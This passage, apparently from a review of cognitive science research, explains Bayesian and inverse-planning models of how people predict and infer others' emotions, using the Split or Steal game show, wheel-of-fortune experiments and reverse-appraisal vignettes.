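The same paper shows that some observers expect a near miss to feel worse even when the distance is meaningless. In one experiment, 150 people read about two men who each needed to roll a six. Jacob rolled a one and Alex rolled a five. Of the 147 people who passed an attention check, 107 (73%) said both men would feel equally bad, 30 thought Alex would feel worse, and 10 thought Jacob would.

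In another experiment, characters tried to find the number 10 among 20 face-down cards. Some characters chose where to look, and observers thought they would feel worst if they picked a card next to the winning one. Other characters guessed the number on a marked card, and observers thought they would feel worst if they guessed 11. In both versions, closeness mattered most for whatever the character had chosen, the location or the number, although the choice gave the character no real control. Ong and colleagues point out that the observers could be mistaken, or they could be right about players, who may well feel that they almost won.

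### What the wheel leaves out

The model gives the same prediction for everyone who gets the same result on the same wheel. It can't distinguish a student who needs the money for rent from a millionaire, and observers in the experiment had no information about such differences. Later research found that people predict different feelings for someone else than for themselves. Ong, Goodman and Zaki (2018), in *Happier Than Thou?*, had 98 people rate the feelings of a character who spun the wheel and 102 people rate how they themselves would feel. The first group predicted stronger reactions. Their disappointment ratings were 0.88 points higher when the prize equalled the expected value and 1.76 points higher when it was $35 below it.

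In a follow-up, observers took a short personality test and learned how a supposed partner had answered it. The less the partner's answers resembled their own, the more strongly they expected the partner to react to the wheel. Slopes such as 0.021 and 0.051 come from judgements of strangers, so they may not apply to friends. The study can't show which judgements are accurate, because all the winnings were imaginary and nobody measured how real winners felt.

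The wheel game also involves only one person, so nobody can be pleased for someone else or envious of them. In *Vicarious emotion predictions integrate information about relationship strength* (2025), Jiang, Smith-Flores and colleagues added an onlooker, whose closeness to the player ranged from −1 for a disliked neighbour to 3 for a sibling. They asked 110 observers to rate the feelings of the player and the onlooker. Each extra dollar won changed the onlooker's predicted happiness by −0.013 + 0.024 × closeness. This is 0.059 for a sibling, so observers expected siblings to share almost fully in the player's good fortune. They expected a neighbour who disliked the player to be less happy the more the player won.

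This model fitted better than one based on emotional contagion, in which the onlooker takes on some of the player's feelings. The contagion model did not include closeness, so the comparison doesn't rule out that people take on more of a sibling's feelings than a stranger's. Real feelings do seem to depend on other people's results. In *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility*, participants' reported happiness rose with a partner's rewards as well as their own.

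Finally, the characters only spin a wheel and make no choices. *Understanding Others' Regret* (Canessa, Motterlini and colleagues, 2009) defines regret as the result of an unfavourable comparison between the option a person chose and the one they rejected, and these characters rejected nothing. The "regret" in the table measures something closer to disappointment, and Ong and colleagues say they avoided that name only because observers were already rating disappointment as an emotion. Without choices by the characters, observers also have no actions from which to infer what they want, and no reason to attribute guilt or pride to them. In the television game show that Houlihan and colleagues modelled, players do make a choice, and their winnings also depend on what another player does.

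## Predicting social emotions in a game of cooperation and betrayal

The British television show *Golden Balls* ended with a game called Split or Steal. Two contestants who had built up a pot of money discussed what to do with it, and usually both promised to split it. Each then secretly chose to split or steal, and they revealed their choices at the same time in front of a studio audience. Houlihan and colleagues used this game to model the emotions that observers attribute to people whose choices affect each other, such as guilt, envy and gratitude.

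The table shows the payoffs for a pot of $100,000, with some of the emotions that observers in their experiments associated with each outcome.

| Player | Opponent | Player wins | Opponent wins | Emotions observers attributed to the player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splits | Splits | $50,000 | $50,000 | Joy, relief, gratitude |
| Splits | Steals | $0 | $100,000 | Disappointment, envy, contempt |
| Steals | Splits | $100,000 | $0 | Joy, but also guilt |
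| Steals | Steals | $0 | $0 | Regret, some guilt |

Stealing doubles the player's winnings if the opponent splits, but if he steals, she gets nothing either way. (This makes the game a "weak" prisoner's dilemma. In the standard version, stealing would also leave her better off when he steals.) A player who cared only about her own winnings would always steal. Contestants on the real show split about half the time, so a model of how observers understand them has to include motives other than money.

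The model infers a player's wants and beliefs from her choice, uses them to compute how she appraises the outcome, and converts these appraisals into intensities for 20 emotions, from devastation to joy.

### Inferring motives from a single choice

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that people dislike unequal outcomes in both directions. Most people hate to end up with less than someone else, which is disadvantageous inequity. Many also dislike taking more than their share, which is advantageous inequity. The model weighs both against money:

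U = w₁ × v(money won) − w₂ × v(advantage) − w₃ × v(disadvantage)

The advantage is how much more the player wins than her opponent, and the disadvantage is how much less. The weights run from 0 to 1 and differ between players. The function v is the natural logarithm of one plus the amount, so an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many. Going from $1,000 to $10,000 adds about as much value as going from $10,000 to $100,000. The model also measures money against what the player expected to win before she saw the pot, an amount it sets at around $1,000, so leaving with nothing counts as a loss.

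The player doesn't know what her opponent will do, so she averages over his two choices, using her belief π that he will split:

E[U(choice)] = π × U(choice, he splits) + (1 − π) × U(choice, he steals)

The softmax rule turns these expected utilities into probabilities of choice, with β fixed at 2. An observer who sees the choice can then work back to the weights and the belief:

P(w, π | choice) ∝ P(choice | w, π) × P(w, π)

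Many combinations of motives could lead someone to split, so the result is a probability for each combination.

A simplified example with invented figures shows how much an observer can learn from a single choice. Suppose the pot is $100,000 and there are only two kinds of player. X dislikes taking more than her share and trusts her opponent. Y wants the money, hates ending up with less than her opponent and expects the worst from others. For easy arithmetic, v is the base-10 logarithm of one plus the amount, β is 1, and players have no prior expectation about their winnings.

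| | Player X | Player Y |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on money | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Weight on advantageous inequity | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Weight on disadvantageous inequity | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Belief that the opponent will split | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Expected utility of splitting | 1.58 | −0.90 |
| Expected utility of stealing | −1.20 | 1.40 |
| Probability of splitting | 0.94 | 0.09 |

If X and her opponent both split, she wins $50,000, which is worth 0.5 × 4.70 = 2.35 to her. If she splits and he steals, she falls $100,000 behind, which lowers her utility by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. Her expected utility for splitting is therefore 0.8 × 2.35 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.58. Stealing from someone who splits would add 2.5 for the money but subtract 0.8 × 5 = 4 for her guilt at coming out ahead, and if both steal she gets nothing. Her expected utility for stealing is therefore 0.8 × (2.5 − 4) = −1.2. The difference of 2.78 means she splits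 94% of the time.

An observer might start out thinking the player is equally likely to be X or Y. If she splits, he should put the chance that she is X at 0.94 ÷ (0.94 + 0.09), or 91%. If she steals, he should put the chance that she is Y at 94%. Her choice also changes his best estimate of how confident she was that the opponent would split. Before she chooses, that estimate is 60%, halfway between X's confidence and Y's. After she splits, it is 76%. This matters for predicting her emotions, because someone who splits and loses everything probably didn't expect to lose.

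In one experiment, 181 people saw a player's choice and the size of the pot, then rated what she wanted and expected. They judged that players who split, compared with those who stole, cared less about money, were more averse to taking more than their share, and minded less about ending up behind. The model's inferences closely matched these ratings. Its starting assumptions about what players want also came from human ratings, averaged over both choices, so the comparison mainly tests whether seeing a choice changes the model's estimates as it changes people's.

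### Adding the audience

Split or Steal players also have to think about how they look. The experimenters told observers that strangers sometimes recognise contestants months or years later. The model therefore adds three reputation terms to the expected utility:

− r₁ × v(pot × E[w₁ | choice]) + r₂ × v(pot × E[w₂ | choice]) + r₃ × v(pot × E[w₃ | choice])

E[w₁ | choice] is how much viewers will think the player cares about money, given what she chose. The other two expectations are how much they will think she cares about each of the two kinds of inequity. The weights r₁, r₂ and r₃ set how much each part of her reputation matters to her. The signs reflect the hypothesis that players want to seem uninterested in money, unwilling to exploit others and unwilling to let others exploit them. The pot is included because a choice should affect a player's reputation more when the stakes are higher.

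To calculate these terms, the player must also do inverse planning. She imagines a viewer inferring her motives from her choice, and she takes his conclusions into account when choosing. The model therefore describes the judgements of an observer who reasons about a player, who in turn reasons about an observer.

In the example, viewers who think X and Y equally likely will estimate the player's weight on advantageous inequity at 0.74 if she splits and 0.14 if she steals. If she cares as much as possible about seeming fair (r₂ = 1), that concern makes splitting worth about 0.7 more to her than stealing. Y prefers stealing by 2.3, so this wouldn't make her split most of the time, but it could lead an undecided player to split.

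In line with this, the observers rated players who split as caring more about seeming unselfish, and players who stole as caring more about seeming like strong competitors.

### Computing appraisals

Once the opponent's choice is known, the model compares the outcome with what the player wanted and expected. It makes four kinds of comparison:

- Achieved utility is how good the outcome was by the player's own standards.
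- Prediction error is the achieved utility minus the utility she expected when she made her choice.
- The opponent counterfactual is how much better things would have been if he had chosen differently, multiplied by the probability she gave to that other choice.
- The player counterfactual is how much better things would have been if she had chosen differently, multiplied by the probability that she would have done so had she known what he was going to do.

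The model makes these comparisons separately for each motive. The next table gives the results for disadvantageous inequity in the example, after the player splits and her opponent steals.

| | Player X | Player Y |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved utility | −1.5 | −4.0 |
| Expected utility | −0.3 | −2.4 |
| Prediction error | −1.2 | −1.6 |
| Opponent counterfactual | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Player counterfactual | 1.2 | 3.9 |

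X gave her opponent only a 20% chance of stealing, so she expected a loss of 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 and suffered one of 1.5. Y gave him a 60% chance of stealing, but she minds being behind so much more than X does that her prediction error is still larger. A purely statistical measure of surprise would be higher for X, because she thought the theft was less likely.

The example understates the difference between X and Y. Houlihan and colleagues convert utilities back to something like a dollar scale before subtracting them, and then compress the result. With their formulas and the example's weights and beliefs, the prediction error is about −3.9 for X and −39 for Y.

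The table also shows that the opponent counterfactual is the prediction error with its sign reversed. This is always true in the simplified version because the opponent has only two choices, so anything the player expected that didn't happen must be the result of the opponent's other choice. In the real model, the conversion to a dollar scale makes this relationship inexact, but the two measures still overlap a good deal, so it is hard to say which of them observers use.

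Money and the two kinds of inequity each have all four appraisals. The reputation terms depend only on the player's own choice, so each has just two appraisals, with no prediction error or counterfactual about the opponent's choice. A measure of how unexpected the opponent's choice was brings the total to 19.

### Learning what the emotion words mean

The model still needs a way to relate appraisals to words such as "envy". In an early version, *A Generative Model of People’s Intuitive Theory of Emotions*, Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) wrote these definitions by hand, drawing on appraisal theory. They defined envy as the pain of disadvantageous inequity, and joy as the sum of the utility of the money, the utility of not exploiting the opponent, and winning more money than expected. They found that the model, without any fitted parameters, reproduced many of the differences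 between outcomes in the ratings of 132 observers, but they didn't report a numerical measure of the fit.

For the 2023 model, Houlihan and colleagues learned the definitions from data. They showed each of 554 observers a video of two contestants negotiating, then eight games, two for every outcome in the payoff table. The pots ranged from $2 to $207,365. Observers saw a photograph of the player taken before the reveal and rated how much of each emotion she would feel, from "not any" to "immense".

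The model predicts each rating with a weighted sum of the 19 appraisals:

emotion = logistic(0.4 × Σ (weight × appraisal) + constant)

The logistic function keeps the prediction between 0 and 1. With 20 emotions there are 380 weights, so the fitting procedure pulls each one towards zero unless the data clearly support keeping it. About half of them were zero to one decimal place.

For gratitude, the achieved utility of money has a weight of 5.9 and its prediction error a weight of 4.3, so observers expect a player to be more grateful if she wins more, and if she wins more than she expected. The opponent counterfactuals for money and disadvantageous inequity have small negative weights, so she is also more grateful if her opponent could have left her with nothing but didn't, unlike with happiness about a lottery win. Caring about being seen as a fierce competitor reduces gratitude.

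Envy depends mainly on disadvantageous inequity. It has a weight of −2.9 on the prediction error and 4.8 on the opponent counterfactual, so a player feels more envy if she is further behind than she expected, and if her opponent could have prevented this. The model would predict more envy for Y than for X. It also distinguishes between two characters in the experiments, a software engineer and a city councillor who both split. Observers thought the engineer cared more about not ending up behind, and both they and the model predicted that he would be more envious than the councillor if his opponent stole.

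Because the appraisals overlap, one weight can compensate for another, so individual weights don't define the emotions, and only the combined prediction can be checked against what observers said. For example, the largest weight for gratitude, 8.0, is on the player's reputation for not taking advantage of people, which is not part of most people's idea of gratitude. Surprise has a negative weight on how unexpected the opponent's choice was. Houlihan and colleagues point out that every emotion has its own pattern of weights, and they think this suggests that observers distinguish all 20. This is fairly weak evidence, since weights fitted to 20 different sets of ratings would rarely be the same.

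### Testing the predictions

For the test, the researchers made up 20 players, each with a photograph and a short description such as "Retired waitress" or "Investment analyst at a hedge fund". A new group of 1,512 observers predicted these players' emotions in 640 situations. The researchers measured agreement with the concordance correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Unlike ordinary correlation, it falls when predictions are consistently too high or too low, or vary too much or too little.

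The researchers also tested two reduced versions of the model, fitting new emotion weights for each. One lacked inverse planning, so it made the same assumptions about a player's wants and beliefs whatever she chose. The other lacked social values, so it used only the achieved utility and prediction error for money.

| Version | Agreement on all predictions | Agreement on adjustments for individual players |
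|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.854 | 0.439 |
| Without inverse planning | 0.762 | 0.089 |
| Without social values | 0.663 | 0.116 |

The middle column covers every player, outcome, pot and emotion. The last column covers only how predictions for a particular player differed from those for players without descriptions, such as how much more envy observers expected from the engineer than from an unspecified person in the same position.

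Removing inverse planning worsened predictions of envy, surprise, relief, gratitude, pride and joy the most. These emotions depend on what a player expected or cared about, which her choice helps to reveal. In the example with X and Y, an observer who learned nothing from the choice would still estimate the player's confidence in her opponent at 60% instead of 76%, and would underestimate how unexpected the theft was for her.

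Without social values, the model could not explain envy, guilt, gratitude or respect. It also predicted joy less accurately, which is more surprising because money explained happiness well in the wheel game. For a pot of a given size, observers expected about as much joy from a player who split and won half as from one who stole and won all of it. A model based only on money would predict more joy for the player who stole. Observers seem to think that taking the other player's half makes winning it less enjoyable.

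The overall figure of 0.854 is impressive, but much of it probably comes from patterns that are easy to capture, such as winners being happier than losers. Even the model that ignores social values reaches 0.663. Houlihan and colleagues compared the full model only with reduced versions of itself. A table of the average ratings for each outcome might also do well, although it would not explain why observers gave those ratings.

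The adjustments for individual players are a better test, because such a table would make the same prediction for everyone and score zero. Both reduced models scored little better than zero. The full model's score of 0.439 is modest, and its ordinary correlation with the observers' adjustments was 0.471, so it accounted for about 22% of their variation. But the observers also disagreed about how to adjust for many of the players, and the model did better for the players on whom they agreed more.

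### Where the personal information came from

The model can't infer from a job description what a retired waitress, for example, is likely to want. For each of the 20 players, it started from the wants and beliefs that the 181 observers in the earlier experiment had attributed to that player, then computed the appraisals and emotions itself. The test therefore shows that people's judgements of a player's motives fit their predictions of her feelings in roughly the way the model implies. Different people made the two sets of judgements, so this consistency can't come from individuals trying to match their own earlier answers.

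Both groups were relying on stereotypes, though, because they knew only the engineer's photograph, employer and choice. If people wrongly think that engineers are especially afraid of being taken advantage of, the model will predict too much envy. A system meant to find out how a particular engineer feels would need evidence about him, such as his earlier choices.

The researchers also excluded observers who failed questions that checked attention and understanding, which left 554 of 998 in the training data and 1,512 of 2,420 in the test data. One question asked what an opponent had probably done if the player was devastated, and the answer depends on the intuitive theory that the researchers were studying. The results therefore describe attentive observers who already agree on the basics of that theory, and they may overstate how consistent people in general are.

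### One game and its vocabulary

The model's definitions of emotions may not apply outside Split or Steal. Observers thought nearly every outcome of the game was surprising, so their ratings contained little information about what makes something more or less surprising. They expected the most surprise from players who split and lost everything, so the model learned to link surprise with unexpectedly falling behind. That definition is adequate for the game but would miss the surprise of someone whose friends throw her a party. Houlihan and colleagues acknowledge that the model will learn little about an appraisal from any situation that doesn't vary it enough.

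The researchers asked only about reactions to the reveal, so they left out hope and fear, which concern outcomes that are still uncertain. They also left out contentment because the show makes every outcome dramatic.

Everyday situations are also harder to specify than a game with two choices and a pot of money. To predict how guilty a woman feels after promising to help her brother move house and not turning up, the model would need a list of what else she could have done, how much she would have given up for each option, and what the rest of the family will think. Human observers seem to fill in these details easily.

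### Choosing events to make someone feel something

People also use their knowledge of emotions to influence each other, for instance when they try to cheer up a friend or make someone feel guilty. Chen, Houlihan and colleagues (2024), in *Intervening on Emotions by Planning Over a Theory of Mind*, tested whether the Split or Steal model could predict how people do this, although the researchers had trained it only to predict emotions. For each possible change to the game, they used the model to predict how strongly a player would feel the target emotion, then applied the softmax rule:

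P(change) ∝ exp(β × predicted intensity of the target emotion)

The first experiment recruited 300 people, and the fastest 10% were excluded. Participants saw the result of a game and a target emotion, and could reverse the player's choice, reverse the opponent's choice or leave both alone. For example, if both players split and the target emotion is guilt, reversing the player's choice means she has stolen from someone who trusted her, and the model predicts more guilt in that situation. The correlation between the model's probabilities and the proportion of people who picked each option was 0.86. It was 0.46 for a model without social values and 0.12 for a model that ignored the target emotion.

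In the second experiment, 250 people designed a whole game, including both players' choices, whether the pot was large or small, and whether the game was televised or anonymous. Chen and colleagues kept the value of β from the first experiment. The model again predicted the choices well, with a correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.16 for the version without social values and 0.40 for the one that ignored the target emotion. It predicted the size of the pot less well. People almost always made the pot large, while for several emotions the model showed little preference, because it predicted nearly the same feelings either way. Perhaps participants wanted to make the event as dramatic as possible, whatever the emotion. The model made no predictions about anonymous games, because its training data came only from the televised version.

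These results suggest that people use the same knowledge to predict emotions and to bring them about. They don't show that this knowledge takes the form of beliefs, desires and appraisals. Chen and colleagues point out that any method that predicted emotions equally well would have given the same results, even if it didn't represent mental states. To test whether people represent them, they suggest asking people to change what a player believes or wants instead of what happens to her.

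The task was also easier than influencing people in real life. Participants could decide that a player had stolen, whereas someone who wants a friend to feel better has to find something she can do. And because the players were imaginary, the study measured only which changes people thought would work.

### Adding relationships

The two contestants in Split or Steal are nearly strangers, so the model has no variable for how close they are. It would presumably need one to predict how a player would feel if her husband stole from her. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that infers how close two people are from what they do together.

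Their main example is food. If two people take bites from the same burrito, observers tend to assume that they are a couple or close friends. Observers are less sure if the two were starving and had no knife, since that would also explain it. The model captures this by adding a cost for discomfort to the usual costs of effort:

discomfort = risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ

Here risk is how much the action exposes people to each other, for example through shared saliva or a confided secret, and γ controls how quickly closeness reduces the discomfort. If, for illustration, sharing a burrito has a risk of 0.8 and γ is 1, the discomfort is 0.72 for colleagues with an intimacy of 0.1 and 0.08 for a couple with an intimacy of 0.9. Colleagues who share a burrito anyway must have wanted it badly or had no easy alternative.

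Chen and colleagues tested the model in six experiments with 1,554 people, who read short stories and judged how much the characters wanted something, how close they were, or how hard the alternatives would have been. The model's predictions correlated with the average changes in people's judgments at between 0.987 and 0.991. These correlations are so high partly because averaging over participants and stories removes most of the noise. The model's ability to generalize across topics is more informative. With weights learned only from stories about food, it did almost as well on stories about touch, personal space and secrets.

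The researchers also avoided writing down every option by hand. They used a language model to suggest what else the characters could have done, usually two to four alternatives, and to rate each for effort, risk and how well it would satisfy the characters. The inverse planning model then reasoned over this list. A similar method might supply the options for the woman who let her brother down. However, the participants and the language model's instructions were both American, and people elsewhere may differ about which actions are uncomfortable.

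The study asked about wants, surroundings and relationships, not emotions, so it doesn't show that closeness would improve predictions of how people feel. Discomfort is a feeling, but the model treats it only as a drawback that people consider before they act. To predict embarrassment after a colleague refuses the shared burrito, a modeller would have to add the steps that Houlihan and colleagues used for Split or Steal, comparing the refusal with what the person expected and with what she could have done instead. *A computational framework for emotion understanding* (Houlihan, 2022) proposes that such appraisals could also help observers interpret ambiguous facial expressions.

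## Inferring events, wants and beliefs from a person's reaction

The easiest thing to infer from a person's reaction is which event occurred, as long as the observer knows what could have happened and what the person wanted. Wants and beliefs are harder to infer, because different combinations of them can lead to the same reaction.

### Guessing the result of a hidden spin

Ong and colleagues tested the easy case in their second wheel-of-fortune experiment. 122 observers watched characters spin wheels, but a grey square hid where each wheel stopped. Observers then saw how the character felt, shown as eight sliders for emotions such as happiness and disappointment, and rated how likely each of the three prizes was. The researchers set the sliders by drawing random values around the average ratings that observers in the first experiment had given for the same result.

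The model sets the prior probability of each prize by the size of its sector, and calculates the likelihood with the equations fitted to the first experiment. For each prize, it predicts how happy the character should be, measures how far the happiness slider is from that prediction, and uses a bell curve to calculate how probable a gap of that size is. It does the same for the other seven emotions, multiplies the eight results together and applies Bayes' rule.

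The researchers fitted only one of the model's parameters to the new data, a noise parameter that widens all the bell curves. The table shows its effect on the wheel from the earlier example, using a single slider and partly invented numbers. The character's happiness is 6, and the bell curve has a standard deviation of 1.5 before widening.

| Prize | Prior | Predicted happiness | Posterior without extra noise | Posterior with curves 3.2 times wider |
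|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 0.40 | 3.5 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| $60 | 0.40 | 6.5 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| $100 | 0.20 | 9.0 | 0.05 | 0.18 |

The model's probabilities correlated with observers' judgements at 0.806. The average judgements of two random halves of the observers correlated at 0.895, so even a good model might not do much better than that. Different people made the forward and backward judgements, so the match suggests that people share a theory of emotion and can use it in both directions.

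The best value for the noise parameter was 3.2, so observers drew much weaker conclusions from the sliders than the forward ratings would justify. Widening the curves that much reduces odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of one prize over another to only about 2 to 1. Ong and colleagues suggest that observers may have doubted that the sliders showed the character's true feelings, misread them slightly, or misjudged the odds. Observers may also have learned less from the sliders than the model assumes, because it treats the eight emotions as separate pieces of evidence. Someone who already knows that a character is very happy learns little from hearing that he isn't sad.

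### Real faces on a game show

*Reasoning about the antecedents of emotions* (Houlihan, Ong and colleagues, 2022) used real reactions from the game show *Golden Balls* instead of emotions shown on sliders. Its 88 silent five-second clips each showed the face and upper body of a player anticipating the reveal and reacting to it. Any obvious sign of the result was masked. After learning the rules, 93 observers watched every clip, saw how much money was in the pot, and guessed whether each of the two players had split or stolen. Each of the four possible outcomes appeared in 22 clips, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

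Observers were right 36.6% of the time, and the best observer scored 53%. They did best when both players had split, identifying 54% of those clips. When both had stolen and won nothing, observers identified only 16%, well below chance, and most often answered that both had split. They also often thought that a player who had taken the whole pot had lost everything to the opponent.

When observers were more confident in their answers, they were more often right about players who had split but less often right about clips in which both players had stolen.

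The clips showed spontaneous expressions from moving players with large sums at stake, advantages that faces in experiments often lack. Observers in a 2016 study of another game show also struggled. They could tell from players' faces whether the preceding event was financially good or bad 62% of the time.

#### Errors that follow a theory

Houlihan and colleagues used the errors to compare two accounts of how people interpret expressions. In the recognition account, people learn which expressions go with which events and match what they see to those patterns. In the reasoning account, they infer what the person feels, then which event would make someone feel that way. Unclear expressions should lead to scattered errors if observers only match patterns, but observers should make the same mistakes as each other if they reason from a wrong theory.

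To model the reasoning account, the researchers collected two more sets of judgements. One group of 135 people watched clips without knowing the outcome and rated how strongly the player felt each of 20 emotions. Another group of 164 people never saw the reactions. They read what both players had chosen and won, saw a photograph of the player from before the reveal, and predicted the same 20 emotions. The model combines the two:

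P(o | x) = Σ P(o | e) × P(e | x)

Here x is the player's expression, and the sum runs over the emotions that people attributed to it. P(e | x) comes from the people who watched the clips. P(o | e) is calculated with Bayes' rule from the predictions of the people who read the descriptions. The prior for each outcome comes from the original 93 observers, who had estimated how other people would answer.

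The model's probabilities agreed closely with the observers' guesses (a concordance correlation of 0.869), even though the researchers had fitted no parameters to those guesses. The model would have been right 33.9% of the time, about as rarely as the observers. Like them, it assigned most clips of games in which both players had stolen to games in which both had split. People who watched those clips evidently saw emotions that people who read the descriptions expected from players who had shared the money.

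To test the recognition account, the researchers replaced the emotions predicted from descriptions with those people saw in players who had actually experienced each outcome. This simulates an observer who knows how players tend to look after each result. Agreement fell to 0.655, even though the researchers tuned this version to fit the observers' guesses as well as possible.

This is good evidence against accurate pattern matching, but it doesn't rule out inaccurate pattern matching. An observer who wrongly believed that players who have both stolen look miserable, perhaps from watching actors in films, could make the same mistakes without thinking about emotions. The reasoning model does have an advantage, because it uses judgements from people who never saw the clips to predict which mistakes observers make. The experimenters also didn't mention emotions to the observers who guessed the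 outcomes.

The study can't show where the observers' theory goes wrong. Players who have both stolen may feel less unhappy than people expect, or they may hide their disappointment from the cameras. In related studies in Houlihan's thesis, observers made detailed and consistent predictions from descriptions of the games, but the emotions they saw in players' expressions did not distinguish the outcomes. What observers knew about a game also changed how they interpreted the player's expression, and a smile that is ambiguous in one situation can be informative in another. Houlihan concludes that isolated expressions may carry little information, and that people make up for this by predicting how someone is likely to feel.

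Observers can also learn from reactions about events unrelated to anyone's motives. According to *Expecting the Unexpected*, after someone looks surprised, even infants aged 12 to 18 months revise what they expect to see.

### Wants and beliefs behind the same request

In both experiments, observers knew roughly what the agent wanted. A reaction can be even more useful when they don't, because different wants and beliefs can lead to the same action.

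Suppose a guest asks for tea. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.) Her host thinks there is a 70% chance that she prefers tea and a 30% chance that she prefers coffee but thinks there is none. She would ask for tea in either case, so the request doesn't change his estimates. Then she notices a pot of coffee and looks dismayed. The probability that she would look dismayed is 0.8 if she prefers coffee and 0.1 if she prefers tea, since she might be dismayed for some unrelated reason.

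| | Prior | Likelihood of dismay | Posterior if she looks dismayed | Posterior if she stays calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers tea | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| She prefers coffee but thought there was none | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.09 |

If she looks dismayed, the host should multiply the prior probability that she prefers coffee by the probability that a coffee lover would look dismayed (0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24), then do the same for tea (0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07). The probability that she prefers coffee is then 0.24 ÷ 0.31, or about 0.77. If she stays calm, it falls to 0.06 ÷ 0.69, or about 0.09. These results depend on how rarely a tea lover would look dismayed. If she'd had a bad day and that probability were 0.3 instead of 0.1, her dismay would raise the probability that she prefers coffee only to 0.53.

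The host can infer both what she wants and what she believed from her dismay, but only because she asked for tea. A guest who preferred coffee and knew about the pot would have asked for coffee, so a coffee lover who asks for tea must have been mistaken. If she had merely looked dismayed at the coffee without asking for anything, the host could guess that she didn't want any, but not whether she had expected it. He couldn't infer her belief from a calm reaction either, because a tea lover doesn't care whether there is coffee.

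### Why one reaction is not enough

Wu and colleagues studied how people infer wants and beliefs at the same time. In their first scenario, a woman called Grace learns that a plane has crashed on a route her coworker John often flies. The eight conditions vary whether she wants him to live or die, whether she believes he was on the plane that crashed or on another, safe flight, and whether he turns out to be alive or dead.

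The model is an extension of the Bayesian formula for reverse appraisal. B and D stand for Grace's belief and desire, A for her action, O for the outcome, R₀ for her reaction to the outcome she expects, and R₁ for her reaction once she knows the actual outcome:

P(B, D | A, O, R₀, R₁) ∝ P(R₁ | B, D, A, O) × P(R₀ | B, D, A) × P(A | B, D) × P(B, D)

In the plane scenario Grace does nothing to cause the outcome, so the researchers left out A. They also left out R₀ when observers didn't see her first reaction. They took the remaining terms from human ratings. In the first experiment, 57 people rated how plausible each combination of want and belief was, and 45 rated how plausible each of Grace's faces was, given what she wanted, what she believed and what happened. A third group of 52 then saw the outcome and her face, and rated the four combinations of want and belief. The researchers compared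 this third group's ratings with the model's output.

The researchers created her faces by blending photographs. They assumed that she would look pleased if she got what she wanted and upset if she didn't, and would also look surprised if the outcome contradicted her belief.

Observers correctly inferred what Grace wanted, but mostly failed to infer what she had believed. They rated the right combination of want and belief above the other three in only two of the eight conditions, and one of those successes is doubtful. When Grace looked pleased that John had died, observers thought she had believed he was on the plane that crashed, whether or not her face also showed surprise, so they were right in only one of the two cases.

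The model had the same difficulty, and its answers correlated with observers' at 0.954. The difficulty makes sense because people had rated a pleased face as plausible if she had wanted the outcome, but had hardly distinguished between faces with and without surprise. If a pleased face is equally likely whether or not she expected John's death, then by Bayes' rule, seeing it does not change the relative probabilities of the two beliefs.

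#### Adding a reaction to what Grace expects

In the next experiment, 57 observers also saw Grace's face while she was expecting a particular outcome, before she learned what had happened to John. They now rated the correct combination above the other three in all eight conditions. The table shows why for the conditions where John died.

| What Grace wants | What she believes | Before she knows | After she learns that he has died |
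|---|---|---|---|
| John to die | He was on the crashed plane | Pleased | Pleased |
| John to live | He was on a safe flight | Pleased | Upset |
| John to die | He was on a safe flight | Upset | Pleased |
| John to live | He was on the crashed plane | Upset | Upset |

Each face alone fits two rows, but each row has a different pair of faces. Her reaction to the news shows what she wants, because the outcome is known. Her earlier face shows whether she believed she would get it. If she looked pleased before the news and upset after it, she wanted John to live and had wrongly thought he was safe. More generally, her belief was false if her expression changed between pleased and upset, and true otherwise.

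The correlation between the model and the observers was 0.953. Wu and Schulz (2017), in *Inferring Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Reactions to Anticipated and Observed Events*, gave young children a similar task.

#### Why observers ignored surprise

Observers in the first experiment should have been able to use surprise to judge whether Grace's belief was true. The surprise was recognizable, since a separate group who saw the faces without the story identified it about as well as the other emotions. Wu and colleagues suggest that observers may have treated it as a sign of stronger feeling, reading a pleased and surprised face as "very pleased".

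A repeat of the experiment tested this with both reactions and unblended faces. When Grace's belief was false, her second face showed only surprise, only pleasure or only distress. The 55 observers rated the right combination highest in 11 of 12 conditions, and the correlation with the model was 0.950. A purely surprised face was therefore useful in most conditions where it appeared, as long as observers had also seen her first face.

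The small exception to the general finding that people can infer wants was a condition in which Grace wanted John to die, thought he was safe, and looked surprised when he died. The ratings suggest that observers inferred her belief, because they rejected both combinations in which she thought he had been on the crashed plane. They were unsure only whether she had wanted him to live. Wu and colleagues instead attribute the exception to observers failing to infer that she had thought he was safe, perhaps because anyone might look shocked at a death.

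### When the agent causes the outcome

In the second scenario, Grace and John visit a chemical factory. Grace finds white powder in an unlabelled container and puts some in John's coffee. She believes either that it is poison or that it is sugar, and she wants him either to live or to die. He drinks the coffee and either lives or dies.

Grace putting powder in John's coffee is easy to understand if she wants to kill him and thinks it is poison, or if she wishes him well and thinks it is sugar. Wu and colleagues call these combinations of desire and belief congruent. The other two, which they call incongruent, are hard to explain. If she wants John to live but thinks the powder is poison, perhaps somebody is forcing her. If she wants him dead but thinks it is sugar, perhaps she is trying to seem helpful while she waits for a better opportunity.

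In the third experiment, 49 observers saw only her reaction to the outcome, as in the first plane experiment. They now identified the right want and belief in all four congruent conditions. As with the guest who asks for tea, the action left two plausible combinations of want and belief, and one reaction was enough for observers to choose between them.

In the incongruent conditions, observers again inferred the right want but the wrong belief every time. In one, Grace believed the powder was poison but wanted John to live, and she looked happy and surprised when he survived. Observers inferred that she had wanted him to live and had thought the powder was sugar, although someone who thinks she has put sugar in a coffee has no reason to be surprised when the drinker survives. They seem to have inferred what she wanted from her face and then picked the belief that would explain her action.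 This suggests that in the congruent conditions, too, they inferred her belief without reading it from her reaction.

The model predicted both the successes and the errors, with a correlation of 0.985. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 52 people and six-second films of a professional actor, the results were similar, with a correlation of 0.908.

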